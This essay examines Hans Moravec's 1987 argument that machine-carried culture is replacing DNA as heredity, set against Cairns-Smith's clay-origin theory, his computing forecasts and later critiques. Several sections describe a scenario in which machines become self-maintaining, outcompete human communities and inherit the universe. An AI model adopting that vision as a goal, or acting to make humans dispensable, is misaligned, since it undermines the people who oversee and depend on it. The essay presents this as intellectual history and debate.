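# Moravec's "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway"

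## The 1987 talk and the theory of life's origin behind it

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the talk "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway" in September 1987 at the first workshop on artificial life, in Los Alamos, New Mexico, and published a chapter of the same name in 1989. He argued that human culture, increasingly carried by machines, is replacing DNA as the carrier of heredity. He took the phrase "genetic takeover" from the Glasgow chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who held that life on Earth began with clay crystals and that organic molecules later took over their role.

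A hereditary material stores and copies the information that one generation passes to the next. In all cellular life today, that material is DNA. In Cairns-Smith's theory, a genetic takeover happens when a new hereditary material, which first arose as a product of organisms based on an older one, replaces the older one. The idea isn't limited to chemistry, and Moravec applied it to human culture.

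### Moravec and the Los Alamos workshop

Moravec was 38 at the time of the talk and had directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh, since 1980. His curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, describes the robot that earned him his Stanford doctorate that year. It had a television camera, was steered remotely by a large computer, and took about five hours to get through a cluttered obstacle course. By 1987 the US Office of Naval Research was funding his work on autonomous mobile robots with a million-dollar grant. He had also been publishing speculative writing since 1979, starting with an article on intelligent machines for the science fiction magazine *Analog*. In June 1987 the newspaper article *Computerized immortality* (Hirsh, 1987) described a vision from robotics and AI research in which anyone who survived another fifty years or so might not have to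 die. Moravec was the first researcher it named.

The workshop ran from 21 to 25 September. Christopher Langton of the Center for Nonlinear Studies at Los Alamos National Laboratory organised it, with sponsorship from his center, the Santa Fe Institute and Apple Computer. About 160 people came, including computer scientists, biologists, physicists and anthropologists. Langton had named the field artificial life. It studies man-made systems that behave like living things, and it hardly existed before that week. In his preface to the proceedings, partly reprinted in jsr's *An Artificial Life Anthology* (2026), Langton recalled searching libraries and finding relevant work almost by accident, often in obscure journals. In *Entries In The First Artificial Life 4-H Show*, a photo report for *Whole Earth Review*, Kelly counted thirty talks and twenty demonstrations. Participants saw simulated flocks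 of birds, flowers grown from a few numerical rules, and programs that competed for space in a computer's memory.

Langton wrote the main text of that article, where he stated the new field's premise that life is a property of how matter is organised, not of the matter itself. He argued that if someone replaced the molecules of a living system with other things that kept the same functional relationships, the new system would be just as alive. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to think that heredity must stay in DNA. Langton partly drew that conclusion himself. Among the common themes of the week, he listed the "sobering realization" that one major stage in the evolution of life on Earth was ending and another beginning, because evolution had produced an organism able to copy, alter or even replace its own genetic information. Moravec's thesis was bolder in its details, but it was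 not unusual in that company.

The best witness to the talk is Larry Yaeger, who filmed the workshop and wrote a guide to the tapes for colleagues at Apple two weeks later. Yaeger (1987), in *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM*, gave its length as 44 minutes and found Moravec "distinctly nervous, but quite humorous". The audience missed most of the humor, including a joke about symbiotic flint arrowheads and another borrowed from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Moravec began with cultural evolution, meaning change over time in the knowledge, skills and artefacts that people pass on by learning and records instead of genes. He then discussed robot experiments at Carnegie Mellon before estimating when computers would match human intelligence. Yaeger thought the estimate "very intriguing" and spent most of his account on it. He did not mention clay, and he mentioned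 the takeover only when giving the talk's title.

Cairns-Smith was also at the workshop. He was interested in artificial systems able to evolve, according to Bibliotheca Alexandrina's *Graham Cairns Smith*, and he spoke for 50 minutes on "Materials for Artificial Organisms", comparing the functions of living things with the imperfect self-copying of some clays. Yaeger's tapes keep the talks almost entirely in their original order. Cairns-Smith's talk comes near the start and Moravec's near the end, just before the closing summary, so anyone who stayed the week heard the original theory from its author before hearing Moravec's use of it.

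### From talk to print

Moravec gave the talk in September 1987. He made the same case to a wide public in *Mind Children*, which Harvard University Press published in October 1988; the title is his name for intelligent machines regarded as humanity's offspring. *Human Culture* (Moravec, 1989) followed on pages 167 to 200 of the workshop's proceedings, which Langton edited for Addison-Wesley. Although it came out after the book, the chapter is more the delayed printed version of the talk than a later summary of the book.

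The contents list in dblp's *ALIFE 1987* shows no chapter by Cairns-Smith. The chapter after Moravec's is by the zoologist Richard Dawkins, who has a claim to part of the idea. In a web essay called *Genetic Takeover*, the programmer Tim Tyler wrote that, as far as he knew, Moravec was the first to suggest a modern takeover. But *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, Tyler's collection of passages on the theory, quotes Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker*, published in 1986. Dawkins observed that cultural evolution is many orders of magnitude faster than evolution by DNA, wondered whether a new takeover was beginning, and expected computers to lead it. He raised the possibility in a few sentences, and Moravec seems to have been the first to build a whole argument on it.

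### The puzzle that the theory was meant to solve

In 1966, Cairns-Smith first suggested that life began with crystals. He gave the theory its full technical form in a 1982 book, also called *Genetic Takeover*, and wrote a popular book on it in 1985. By the time of the workshop, the theory was well known outside chemistry. *Scientific American* had published an article by him in June 1985, and a character in John Updike's novel *Roger's Version* (1986) announces that clay is the answer to how life arose. Hazen (2005) used that speech as an epigraph in *Genesis*. Cairns-Smith readily admitted that he had no direct evidence for the theory.

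Cairns-Smith started from the difficulty of explaining how the machinery of modern cells first arose. Cells copy DNA with the help of proteins, and they build those proteins from instructions in DNA. Each part of this machinery depends on nearly all the others, so it is hard to see how it could have come together piece by piece. In *Seven clues to the origin of life* (1985), he also pointed out that it takes about a dozen and a half chemical steps to make a nucleotide, the unit from which cells build DNA and its close relative RNA, and that many of the intermediate substances are unstable. He doubted that the early Earth could have supplied nucleotides ready-made.

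To explain how the cell could have arisen, Cairns-Smith compared it to a stone arch, which stands only when every stone is in place. Masons can build an arch one stone at a time because they support it with scaffolding, which they later remove. Cairns-Smith proposed that DNA and protein also had a scaffolding, an earlier kind of organism that was simple enough to arise by itself and had a different hereditary material.

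He used the analogy of a rope to answer the objection that a line of descent cannot survive a change in its genetic material. No single fibre runs the whole length of a rope, and a rope can be all hemp at one end and all sisal at the other, as long as the sisal fibres start before the hemp fibres end. Similarly, parents pass on a bundle of genes to their offspring. New genes can join the bundle and old ones can drop out, and in principle they need not all be made of the same substance. For a time, then, organisms would have had genes of two kinds.

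### How clay could have given way to RNA and DNA

The first step is a crystal that copies its own flaws. Clay minerals are tiny crystals that form in water after it has weathered hard rock. A crystal of kaolinite, a common clay, is a stack of thin layers. The atoms in each layer form a lopsided pattern that can point in any of three directions, and a real layer is a patchwork of zones that point different ways. X-ray studies show that the direction in one layer tends to recur in the layers above and below, and some kaolinite crystals grow into long grooved columns whose complicated cross-section stays the same over thousands of layers. Cairns-Smith inferred that each new layer copies the patchwork beneath it, though he called this a conjecture. If such a column snaps across, both pieces carry the same pattern and can keep growing, which amounts to reproduction with inheritance.

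Crystals are also good at correcting mistakes as they grow, but Cairns-Smith replied that repeating a flaw is often easier than removing it. If a new layer reverted to a uniform pattern, it would fit better along the boundaries between zones but clash with the layer below over most of its area. Large zones would therefore copy accurately but hold less information, and the flaws would have to be ones that hardly affect the crystal's stability. He thought that clays could also store information in the order in which different layers are stacked, or in the places where aluminium atoms replace silicon within a layer.

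Evolution requires some patterns to do better than others, as well as copying. To explain how this could happen, Cairns-Smith imagined clay growing in the pores of a sandstone, fed by water seeping through. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, in a passage that Tyler quotes, describe the selection: crystals that are too loose wash away, and crystals that are too dense block the flow of the solution that feeds them. A defect that led to a texture between these extremes would spread. Cairns-Smith had in mind illite, a clay that grows in marine sandstones as thin flexible strips. He suggested that in a fast current the strips might fluff up into a tangle and slow the water that would otherwise dissolve them. An illite crystal often has only three or four layers, so it could hold very little information, but one with a hundred layers could hold a good deal. Later clay genes might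 also have acted indirectly, by causing other clays to form around them as glue or protection.

In the third step, the clay organisms begin to make and use organic molecules. Under ultraviolet light, simple iron salts in water can turn carbon dioxide into formic acid, and damp titanium dioxide containing some iron can turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Ordinary minerals do this inefficiently, but Cairns-Smith argued that evolved clays could have done it far better, with iron atoms to absorb the light and thin layers to separate the products before the reactions could reverse. He compared such an organism to an automatic factory, where the layout of the plant fixes the order of operations. A modern bacterium is more like a kitchen, because its enzymes select the molecules they act on.

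The clay organisms had to benefit from this chemistry at once, and Cairns-Smith listed possible uses for it. Formic acid steadies the acidity of the water in which clay crystallises. Oxalic acid and amino acids hold metal ions in solution, which helps clay to form. Parts of nucleotides slip between clay layers or stick to their edges, and might have tied crystals together. Long chains of sugars can thicken water into slime or jelly, which might have kept a colony of clay wet and in the light.

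In his account, RNA-like chains were at first building material, useful for building complicated shapes because their segments lock together. This pairing also lets one chain serve as a template for another, so the ability to copy information came as a by-product. Once the order of units in a chain affected how it folded, and the folded shape was useful to the organism, natural selection could act on the chains as well as on the clay. Cairns-Smith's own summary in *Genetic Takeover* describes organisms at this stage as having both inorganic and organic genes.

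In Cairns-Smith's theory, RNA-like molecules came to help join amino acids into chains, which became proteins. Proteins gradually took over the work of the clay apparatus, including its catalysts and membranes, until the organic genes controlled their own synthesis and no longer needed the clay. He thought the organic system won because, in a contest over the control of molecules, "the system with the smallest fingers will win". Organic machinery can be much smaller and more precise because carbon compounds hold their atoms more firmly than clay crystals do in water, where a crystal that assembles itself easily also falls apart easily.

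In this theory, the structure of the new genetic material does not derive from that of the old. DNA is not a modified clay, and no mechanism ever translated the patterns in clay crystals into sequences of nucleotides. Tyler stressed that this removed a major constraint on the problem. Biologists had tended to assume that new genetic machinery must be able to read the old genes, and therefore that the first hereditary material must have resembled DNA. If the second material is instead made under the control of the first, there is no limit to how different the two can be. Tyler added that something may still pass between them, since the old genes shape the surroundings in which the new ones evolve, and each new part tends to take over a job that an old part was already doing.

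Natural selection has no foresight, so clay could not have made RNA for the sake of what RNA would later become. The theory therefore requires that each stage benefited the organisms alive at the time, which at first were clay. Cairns-Smith gave the example of the cat's tongue, which did not evolve for grooming but turned out to be good at it, and so made a fur coat more practical. Similarly, on this account, the molecules that eventually displaced the clay first spread because they helped it grow.

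## Moravec's argument, step by step

Moravec's argument is a short history of human heredity followed by a forecast. It starts with animals defined almost entirely by their genes and ends with machines that need neither genes nor people. Unless another work is named, the steps given here come from passages of *Mind Children* collected on the web page *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*.

### From genes to machines

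Moravec writes that humans descend from organisms "defined almost totally by their organic genes". These ancestors correspond to the first clay organisms in Cairns-Smith's theory, which had a single hereditary material. The word "organic" seems to allude to that theory, since biologists who know of only one kind of gene would not need it.

The next step is culture, which began once genes had built brains that could learn and people passed on what they had learned without putting it into DNA. This information collected in nervous systems, then in libraries and computers. The matching stage in the clay story is when the crystals start to make organic molecules. Like those molecules, culture was a product of organisms with the older hereditary material, and it helped them at first. People who knew how to make spears and fire could raise more children, so genes for brains that could learn such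 skills spread.

In the third step, Moravec concluded that culture evolved faster because printing with movable type, and the inventions that followed it, sped up the flow of cultural information. This step matches the clay story only loosely. Cairns-Smith thought that organic molecules took over because they could control chemistry on a finer scale than clay could, whereas Moravec's new hereditary system takes over mainly because it is faster.

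In the fourth step, machines take over the upkeep of culture. Moravec granted that culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings", but he observed that machines, themselves products of culture, do more of the work of maintaining and extending it every year. Proteins did the same in the clay story when they gradually took over the jobs of the mineral apparatus. Much of the argument depends on this step, because genes become dispensable only if something other than a human body can use cultural information. Books in a library are useful only if people, who depend on DNA, copy them and act on what they contain. Writing and printing could therefore have gone on enlarging culture forever without threatening the position of genes.

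In Moravec's account, the takeover is complete when machines have enough knowledge to handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next. In Cairns-Smith's theory, the corresponding moment came when the organic genes controlled their own synthesis and no longer needed clay.

This condition concerns independence, so billions of people could live alongside machines that met it. Machines that outdid people at every intellectual task would still fail it if they relied on human miners and factory workers for their parts. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec imagined people staying on Earth in a nature preserve subsidised from space, with their biological heritage stored "in libraries at least", while the machines spread through the universe. The opening of *Mind Children* is harsher, describing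 a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change", which is more than his condition requires.

The two takeovers also differ in foresight. Clay crystals could not anticipate RNA, but Moravec thought that evolution had, perhaps by accident, produced a species with a little of the foresight that natural selection lacks, and that people could use it to steer what came next.

### Why the takeover was already "underway"

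Moravec said "underway" because he thought humanity had already reached the mixed stage, like Cairns-Smith's organisms with both mineral and organic genes. In 1991 he described people as having two forms of heredity, DNA and culture. Culture passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. He judged that it was "already by far the larger part of us" in information content.

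Moravec gave no figures for that comparison, but his later estimates suggest its scale. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated the human genome at a few billion bits and the brain's memory at about 100 trillion bytes, assuming one byte for each connection between neurons. By those estimates, a brain can hold more than 100,000 times as much as a genome. However, much of what a brain holds is personal experience and skills such as walking, which are not culture. Size is also weak evidence of a takeover, because even a very large culture still needs genes to build the brains that use it.

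The better support for "underway" is that each of a series of inventions has moved a larger share of essential human activity outside human bodies and minds. Moravec argued that human minds evolved to store what a Stone Age life required, and that people have used these inventions to keep up with a more complicated world. They divided labour, used poetry and schooling as aids to memory, later kept written records, and most recently built machines that do some of their thinking for them. This trend supports a claim about direction, but it doesn't show that the takeover must be completed. A mixed stage could in principle last indefinitely.

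Moravec thought the mixed stage was an unhappy one. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children* for *The New Yorker*, quoted the book's description of people as "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture", with many biological traits out of step with the inventions of their minds. In the 1991 essay, Moravec gave the example of work. Human instincts about it probably formed over 100,000 years of hunting and gathering, he wrote, whereas farming is less than 10,000 years old and demands more labour of a kind those instincts don't suit. Another example was death, when a person's genes usually survive in children and relatives but much of what the person has learned is lost. Leithauser was reminded of Dr Jekyll, who wanted to house the two sides of his nature in separate identities.

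### What his essays of the 1970s already contained

Moravec had most of the argument a decade before the workshop. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he wrote at Stanford in 1976 and revised in 1978, concludes that intelligent machines are the final step in "a revolution in the nature of life", and that cultural and technological evolution may completely replace evolution by DNA, random mutation and natural selection. The essay does not mention clay or use the term "genetic takeover", but its timeline of life places "DNA genetics?" after the first cells and photosynthesis. Moravec was evidently open to the idea that life had begun with some other form of heredity.

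Moravec also explains why culture should evolve faster than genes. He thought the basic process was the same in both: try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes from different lines. But people can predict how simple trials will turn out, so they can skip many of the bad ones. Their successes also bring wealth and better communication, which support further trials.

He then argued that engineers should be able to match anything evolution had made. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, but a designer who works in stages can avoid searching most of them. If a device has 30 parts with two options for each, searching every combination takes about a billion trials. If the designer instead settles the parts in six groups of five, each group takes 32 trials and the whole device takes 192, plus some effort to plan how the groups fit together.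 The result is usually bulkier and less efficient than the best possible design. Moravec argued that evolution had to work this way too, building cells from proteins and organs from cells. He inferred that if evolution has managed to produce something, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly hard.

The 1976 essay also describes a mechanism of selection that the quotations from *Mind Children* mostly take for granted. Machines would be cheaper to make and maintain than people, could live in open space, and could work as engineers on their own improvement. Among mixed communities of humans and machines in space, those with more machines per person would grow faster and eventually account for most of the intelligent activity in the solar system. The ratio of people to machines would approach zero, and the heir to the universe would be a descendant of "our culture, but not our genes".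 Differences in growth rate could produce this outcome without any attack, provided that the human members do slow their communities down and that no rule or agreement holds the faster ones back.

### The first forecast, and why it failed

All of this depended on machines as capable as people, and Moravec thought the main obstacle was a lack of computing power. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he recalled disagreeing with John McCarthy, the founder of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who held that existing computers lacked only the right programs. Moravec worked on robot vision, where his computer needed hours to fully match the views from two cameras, and he believed the machines themselves were far too slow.

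In 1976 Moravec estimated the shortfall in two ways. He first supposed that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations per second, each to an image of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard research computer of the time, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He then treated the brain as 40 billion switches that can each change state a thousand times a second, which gave a factor of a few million. He settled on a round figure of one million.

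Moravec then assumed that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. On that basis, a million dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 1986, and fifteen years later the same power would cost as much as a pocket calculator. If software kept pace, machines that could think as well as people would begin to appear in about ten years.

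That didn't happen. The forecast had assumed a thousandfold gain in a decade, but by 1991 Moravec was describing the historical rate as a thousandfold every twenty years. In his 1998 paper, he added that most AI researchers had not seen even that improvement. From 1960 to 1990, their computers became much cheaper but stayed at about one million instructions per second, because the savings were used to give more people their own machines.

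### From the retina to the brain

For the talk and the book, Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, calculations per second. That was the speed of a Cray 2, one of the fastest supercomputers of the 1980s.

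Moravec multiplied his figure for the retina by 10,000 to get ten trillion calculations per second for the whole brain. In the retrospective note *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he said that he had scaled up by the number of neurons. The multiplier is much less certain than the retina figure. His 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, while by volume the brain is about 100,000 times larger. His multiplier lies between the two, and a tenfold error in either direction would move the date by six or seven years at the rate of growth he assumed.

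That rate, a thousandfold in twenty years, is about ten doublings, or one every two years. Going from a Cray 2 to ten trillion calculations per second takes a 10,000-fold gain, or slightly more than 13 doublings. The Macintosh computers of the time, which ran at about half a million instructions per second, needed 24 doublings to reach the same speed. Moravec also noted that computer makers had shortened the doubling time to 18 months in the 1980s, so the table gives dates for both rates, counting from September 1987.

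| Starting point | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every two years | Date if it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray 2 | 13.3 | 2014 | 2007 |
| Macintosh | 24.3 | 2036 | 2024 |

Yaeger reported Moravec's answer as 20 years for a supercomputer (about 2007) and 50 for a distant descendant of the Macintosh (about 2037). These dates fit the faster and slower rates, respectively. In the book, Moravec expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach that power before 2010 and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, the book's timetable for machines that could actually match people was forty years.

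Moravec gave separate dates for the two kinds of computer because price matters as much as speed. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

### When the hardware arrived

The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec predicted. IBM's ASCI White supercomputer had a theoretical peak of about 12 trillion calculations per second in 2000, and Japan's Earth Simulator ran a standard test at about 36 trillion in 2002, but both cost far more than $10 million. In 2003, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple Macintoshes into a machine that reached ten trillion for about $5 million. By 2017, a single personal computer with a $700 graphics card could do as much, and by the end of 2020 so could a $500 games console.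 These personal machines came 30 to 33 years after the talk, in which Moravec had allowed 50 years.

This comparison slightly favors the later machines. Graphics chips reach such speeds only when they do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and Moravec had a general-purpose computer in mind. He drew a similar distinction in 1998 for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He rated it at three million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) for chess and only a thousand MIPS for anything else.

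By then Moravec had raised his estimate for the brain tenfold, to 100 trillion calculations per second, because he now scaled up from the retina by volume. In support, he noted that Deep Blue had roughly equalled Kasparov with a thirtieth of that computing power, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support because he had no independent measure of that efficiency, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate. He expected home computers to reach 100 trillion calculations per second before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, released in 2025 for about $2,000, can do that many simple arithmetic operations per second.

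None of these machines became humanlike when it passed the mark. Scientists used the Earth Simulator to model oceans and the atmosphere, much as Moravec had predicted that the largest computers would go to physical simulations. His number is an estimate of the computing power needed to do a brain's work with very efficient programs. Such programs existed for edge detection, which is why he could use the retina as a yardstick, but not for most of what the rest of the brain does. His estimate also allows only about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real one. Someone who copied a brain neuron by neuron, without any shortcuts, would therefore need much more power.

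A machine would also need enough memory to match the brain, which Moravec estimated in 1998 holds about 100 trillion bytes. The 2025 graphics card has 32 billion bytes of its own, about 3,000 times less. Learning also takes more computing power than using what has been learned. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robot programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the results into each robot. A machine that matches the brain's speed might therefore be able to run a mind that has already been trained but have far too little computing power to train one.

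Moravec expected the hardware to be ready before the takeover was complete. *The Universal Robot* sets out a schedule in which each generation of robots adds an ability to the last. Robots with roughly the brainpower of a reptile would arrive between 2000 and 2010, and robots that learn from reward and punishment in the following decade. Robots of the 2020s would rehearse their actions in a simulated world, and those of the 2030s would also reason. He expected machines that could do every essential task, and so keep a society running without people, in 2050 or later.

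## Whether machines and culture can replace genes

### The clay theory today

Most researchers on the origin of life have set clay genes aside. The review *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life* leaves them out because experiments have not supported Cairns-Smith's scenario. One researcher, Weiss, published a result that seemed to support it, reporting that silicate clay could replicate. But according to Stewart and Erastova (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Layered Minerals in the Emergence and Preservation*, his study proved impossible to reproduce, and work on other minerals found no sustained transfer of information from the original crystal.

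However, Henriques (2016), in *The idea that life began as clay crystals is 50 years old*, found only a handful of experiments testing the theory in half a century. Dieter Braun of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich told her that a proper test would require tracking nanometre-sized crystals under water for days, which no existing technique allowed. Cairns-Smith tried for years to test the theory but never got the funding. His wife recalled that geologists in California accepted his geology but doubted his chemistry, and that an audience at NASA accepted the chemistry but doubted his biology.

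The most direct test came from the laboratory of Bart Kahr, a crystallographer now at New York University. *Test of Cairns-Smith’s ‘crystals-as-genes’ hypothesis* (Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues, 2007) used potassium hydrogen phthalate, which forms larger and better crystals than clay. The team studied screw dislocations, columns in a crystal where part of the structure has slipped slightly out of line. Cairns-Smith had compared these to the holes in a computer punch card. A small hill grows where each column reaches the surface, so the hills show the pattern of dislocations. The team split "mother" crystals, let the "daughters" grow further in a solution with fluorescent dye, and compared the glowing patterns.

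The daughters inherited their mothers' dislocations, but Kahr told Henriques that they typically had at least as many new ones. At that rate, the original pattern makes up no more than half of the daughter's dislocations, a quarter of the granddaughter's and about 3% after five generations. Selection cannot build on an advantage that disappears so quickly.

This result counts against one way of storing information in one kind of crystal. Cairns-Smith had proposed others for clay, such as the direction of each layer's pattern, and nobody has measured how faithfully clay copies those. Artificial crystals, which did not exist on the early Earth, do better. Rebecca Schulman, a bioengineer at Johns Hopkins University, built crystals from tiny DNA tiles that stick together, and showed that the order of the tiles could store information and pass it on as the crystal grew. Erik Winfree, who was senior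 author on a paper about crystals of this type, judged that Cairns-Smith's "principles and mechanisms are sound", according to Caltech's *Researchers Demonstrate Possible Primitive Mechanism of Chemical Info Self-Replication*.

Clay still has a place in research on life's origin, but as an aid to organic chemistry. Chemists have known for more than fifty years that its layers concentrate organic molecules and speed up the joining of amino acids into chains. If that was its only role, clay never carried heredity, so organic molecules could not have taken heredity over from it.

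### What the argument loses without clay

If life did not begin in clay, Moravec loses his precedent for living things replacing one hereditary material with an unrelated one. That makes it harder to present the modern takeover as the second case of something evolution is known to do, or to expect more takeovers after it, as Tyler did in *Genetic Takeover*.

The change from RNA to DNA may be a milder precedent. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, cite it as the best-studied case of one system of inheritance replacing another. They think DNA probably replaced RNA because it is more stable. A change from DNA to computer memory would be a far bigger break. RNA and DNA are close chemical relatives, and enzymes can copy a sequence directly from one into the other, so DNA could start with sequences already stored in RNA. Cells also still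 use RNA to carry instructions.

Each step of the argument is a claim about culture and machines that can be checked without knowing how life began, so the argument doesn't depend on the clay theory. The modern takeover is easier than the ancient one in one respect, because laboratories now routinely read DNA into computer files and build DNA from those files, whereas no mechanism ever translated clay patterns into RNA. Human genes could therefore survive as records in the new medium, as Moravec expected.

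### The leash

The best-known objection to culture's independence from genes predates Moravec's talk. In *Genes, Mind, and Culture* (1981), Charles Lumsden and the biologist Edward O. Wilson argued that natural selection acts on genes so as to "keep culture on a leash". Genes build the brains people learn with, and those brains take to some customs more easily than others. If a group is genetically inclined towards customs that leave it with few surviving children, the genes behind those inclinations become rarer.

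In 2014 Claire El Mouden and colleagues gave the objection a more exact form in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*. They used the Price equation, a piece of bookkeeping that splits the change in a population's average for any trait into two parts:

average *w* × change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, such as height, and *w* is the number of offspring the individual leaves. The covariance term measures selection and is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term measures transmission, meaning how far offspring differ from their parents on average. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict anything alone. It is useful because anyone who applies it must define what counts as an offspring.

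*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* defines cultural fitness as the ability to influence what future minds contain, which need not be related to having children. A person's cultural offspring are the people they influence. Suppose that half of a population values long years of study. Its members average one child and teach three pupils each, while everyone else averages two children and teaches one pupil. The half that values study then produces a third of the next generation's children but three quarters of its lessons, so its value can spread even though its members have fewer children.

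El Mouden and colleagues argued that such a mismatch cannot last. Collins, in *The interplay of genetic and cultural evolution*, explains why with the example of a mutant who pays more attention to customs that favour having children. Such mutants leave more descendants, so their way of learning spreads, and eventually people again copy the customs that help their genes. People also have defences that evolved long ago, such as nausea, which works against any fashion for eating poison. The paper concluded that culture cannot become completely autonomous, and it cited Lumsden and Wilson's leash with approval.

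*An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover*, a September 2014 post on the blog On Memetics, replies bluntly that selection can favour an outcome that never comes about. Selection surely worked against the disappearance of the dodo, but the dodo still went extinct. Parasites can also exterminate their hosts, as avian malaria and bird pox probably did to many Hawaiian birds in the late nineteenth century. This is more likely when the parasite can live on several species and so doesn't need any one of them. On this view, people should start to worry once networked machines can copy culture without human help.

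The parasite comparison shows that the leash on culture works only through human learners. People can make a harmful custom die out by being more selective about what they learn, but only if the custom needs human learners. Their selectiveness can't stop information that machines copy, store and use among themselves. El Mouden and colleagues may well be right about culture that people carry, and Moravec could accept their result, since his forecast concerns culture that machines carry on without people.

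The leash also works slowly. Kelly, in *Out of Control*, describes Lumsden and Wilson's "thousand-year rule", their calculation that genetic change can catch up with cultural change in about a thousand years. A simple example gives a similar figure. Suppose 1% of people carry a gene that protects them from a custom that keeps families small, and they have 10% more children than everyone else. In the simplest model of selection, the gene reaches 1.3% of people after three generations and half of them after about 48, or roughly 1,200 years. Moravec's schedule puts machines that could keep a society running at around 2050, fewer than three generations after his talk, so genes would hardly have begun to respond by then.

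That leaves the defences people already have, such as a fear of death or a wish for grandchildren, which need no new mutation and could influence voters or engineers within a year. If anything holds culture back in the time Moravec allowed, it will be these evolved preferences acting through human decisions, and they are a much less reliable defence than the long-run mathematics suggests.

Some supporters of Wilson's claim that genes hold culture on a leash have softened their position. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who helped found the study of how genes and culture evolve together, once wrote that culture was on a leash, even if the dog was big and clever. Richerson later said that if culture is driving genetic change, it is far from clear that genes are in control. In 2012 Wilson still discounted the belief that robotic intelligence might replace human intelligence.

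### Genes in second place

Waring, an economist, and Wood, an ecologist, both at the University of Maine, have come closest to putting Moravec's claim that a genetic takeover is underway into scientific form. In a theory published in *BioScience* in 2025, they argue that culture is replacing genes as humans' main system of inheritance, and that this is also making groups, rather than individuals, the units that evolve.

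They explain culture's speed with a version of the breeder's equation, which breeders use to predict how much a trait will change. The rate of change equals *h*²*S*/*G*, where *h*² is the share of variation that is inherited, *S* is the strength of selection and *G* is the time between generations. A human generation takes decades, but a cultural generation, the time between learning something and passing it on, can take seconds. If all else is equal, a skill that people pass on every year changes 25 times as fast as a gene passed on every 25 years. People can also raise *S* by choosing whom to copy, and teachers can raise *h*² by correcting mistakes.

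Waring and Wood divide the transition into three stages. Genes first evolve a capacity for culture, and they think the leash accurately describes only this stage. Genes and culture then help each other evolve, as when dairying favoured adults who could digest milk. Finally, culture solves problems before genes can respond. They estimate that humanity entered this last stage recently and is still far from completing it.

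The evidence offered for the last stage is mostly medical. Surgeons perform caesarean sections on women who might otherwise have died in labour, and a daughter born this way is more likely to need the operation herself. Surrogacy lets people have children when they previously could not, and University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* adds eyeglasses to the list. These cases show that culture has weakened selection on some genes and helped more genes into the next generation, including ones that selection would have removed.

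Waring and Wood consider the worldwide fall in birth rates perhaps their strongest evidence, because people seem to be having fewer children to gain education, wealth and status. Collins instead uses low fertility in rich countries as an example of a temporary mismatch that selection will correct. Both theories predict low fertility now but differ on what happens over many centuries, so we can't use today's birth rates to tell which is right.

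To track the transition, Waring and Wood propose an index that compares how much of the variation among people is due to culture and how much to genes. It runs from zero, when genes explain all the variation, to one, when culture does. They have not yet measured it across human traits as a whole, and they concede that genes still have an "overwhelmingly large role" in shaping those traits.

Even a score of one would not mean that culture had replaced genes, because the index measures differences between people. Almost everyone has two lungs, so the number hardly varies, yet nobody could grow lungs without DNA. Culture could explain every difference between two people even if both still needed genes to build their hearts, hands and brains.

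Waring and Wood's description of the far future fits this. McCall's *Culture Could Be Driving Human Evolution and Turning Us Into Superorganisms* quotes their published speculation that genes will become "secondary structures" that encode the body's design while culture governs them. Their superorganism is a human society, with hospitals and laws that control how its members reproduce. In Cairns-Smith's terms it is a mixed organism whose newer genes are in charge, whereas Moravec's takeover is complete only when the older genes are unnecessary.

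### Whether machines can keep themselves going

For Moravec, the takeover is complete when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. They have made the most progress on the parts of this that are software.

Software can move a calculation away from a broken chip, but people still maintain the hardware. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model in 2024 on 16,384 graphics chips, 419 unexpected faults interrupted the work in 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from hardware, but software dealt with nearly all of them by restarting the job, and engineers had to do substantial work by hand only three times. Technicians replace failed parts, and other people look after the cooling, the power stations and the transmission lines. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the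 world's consumption.

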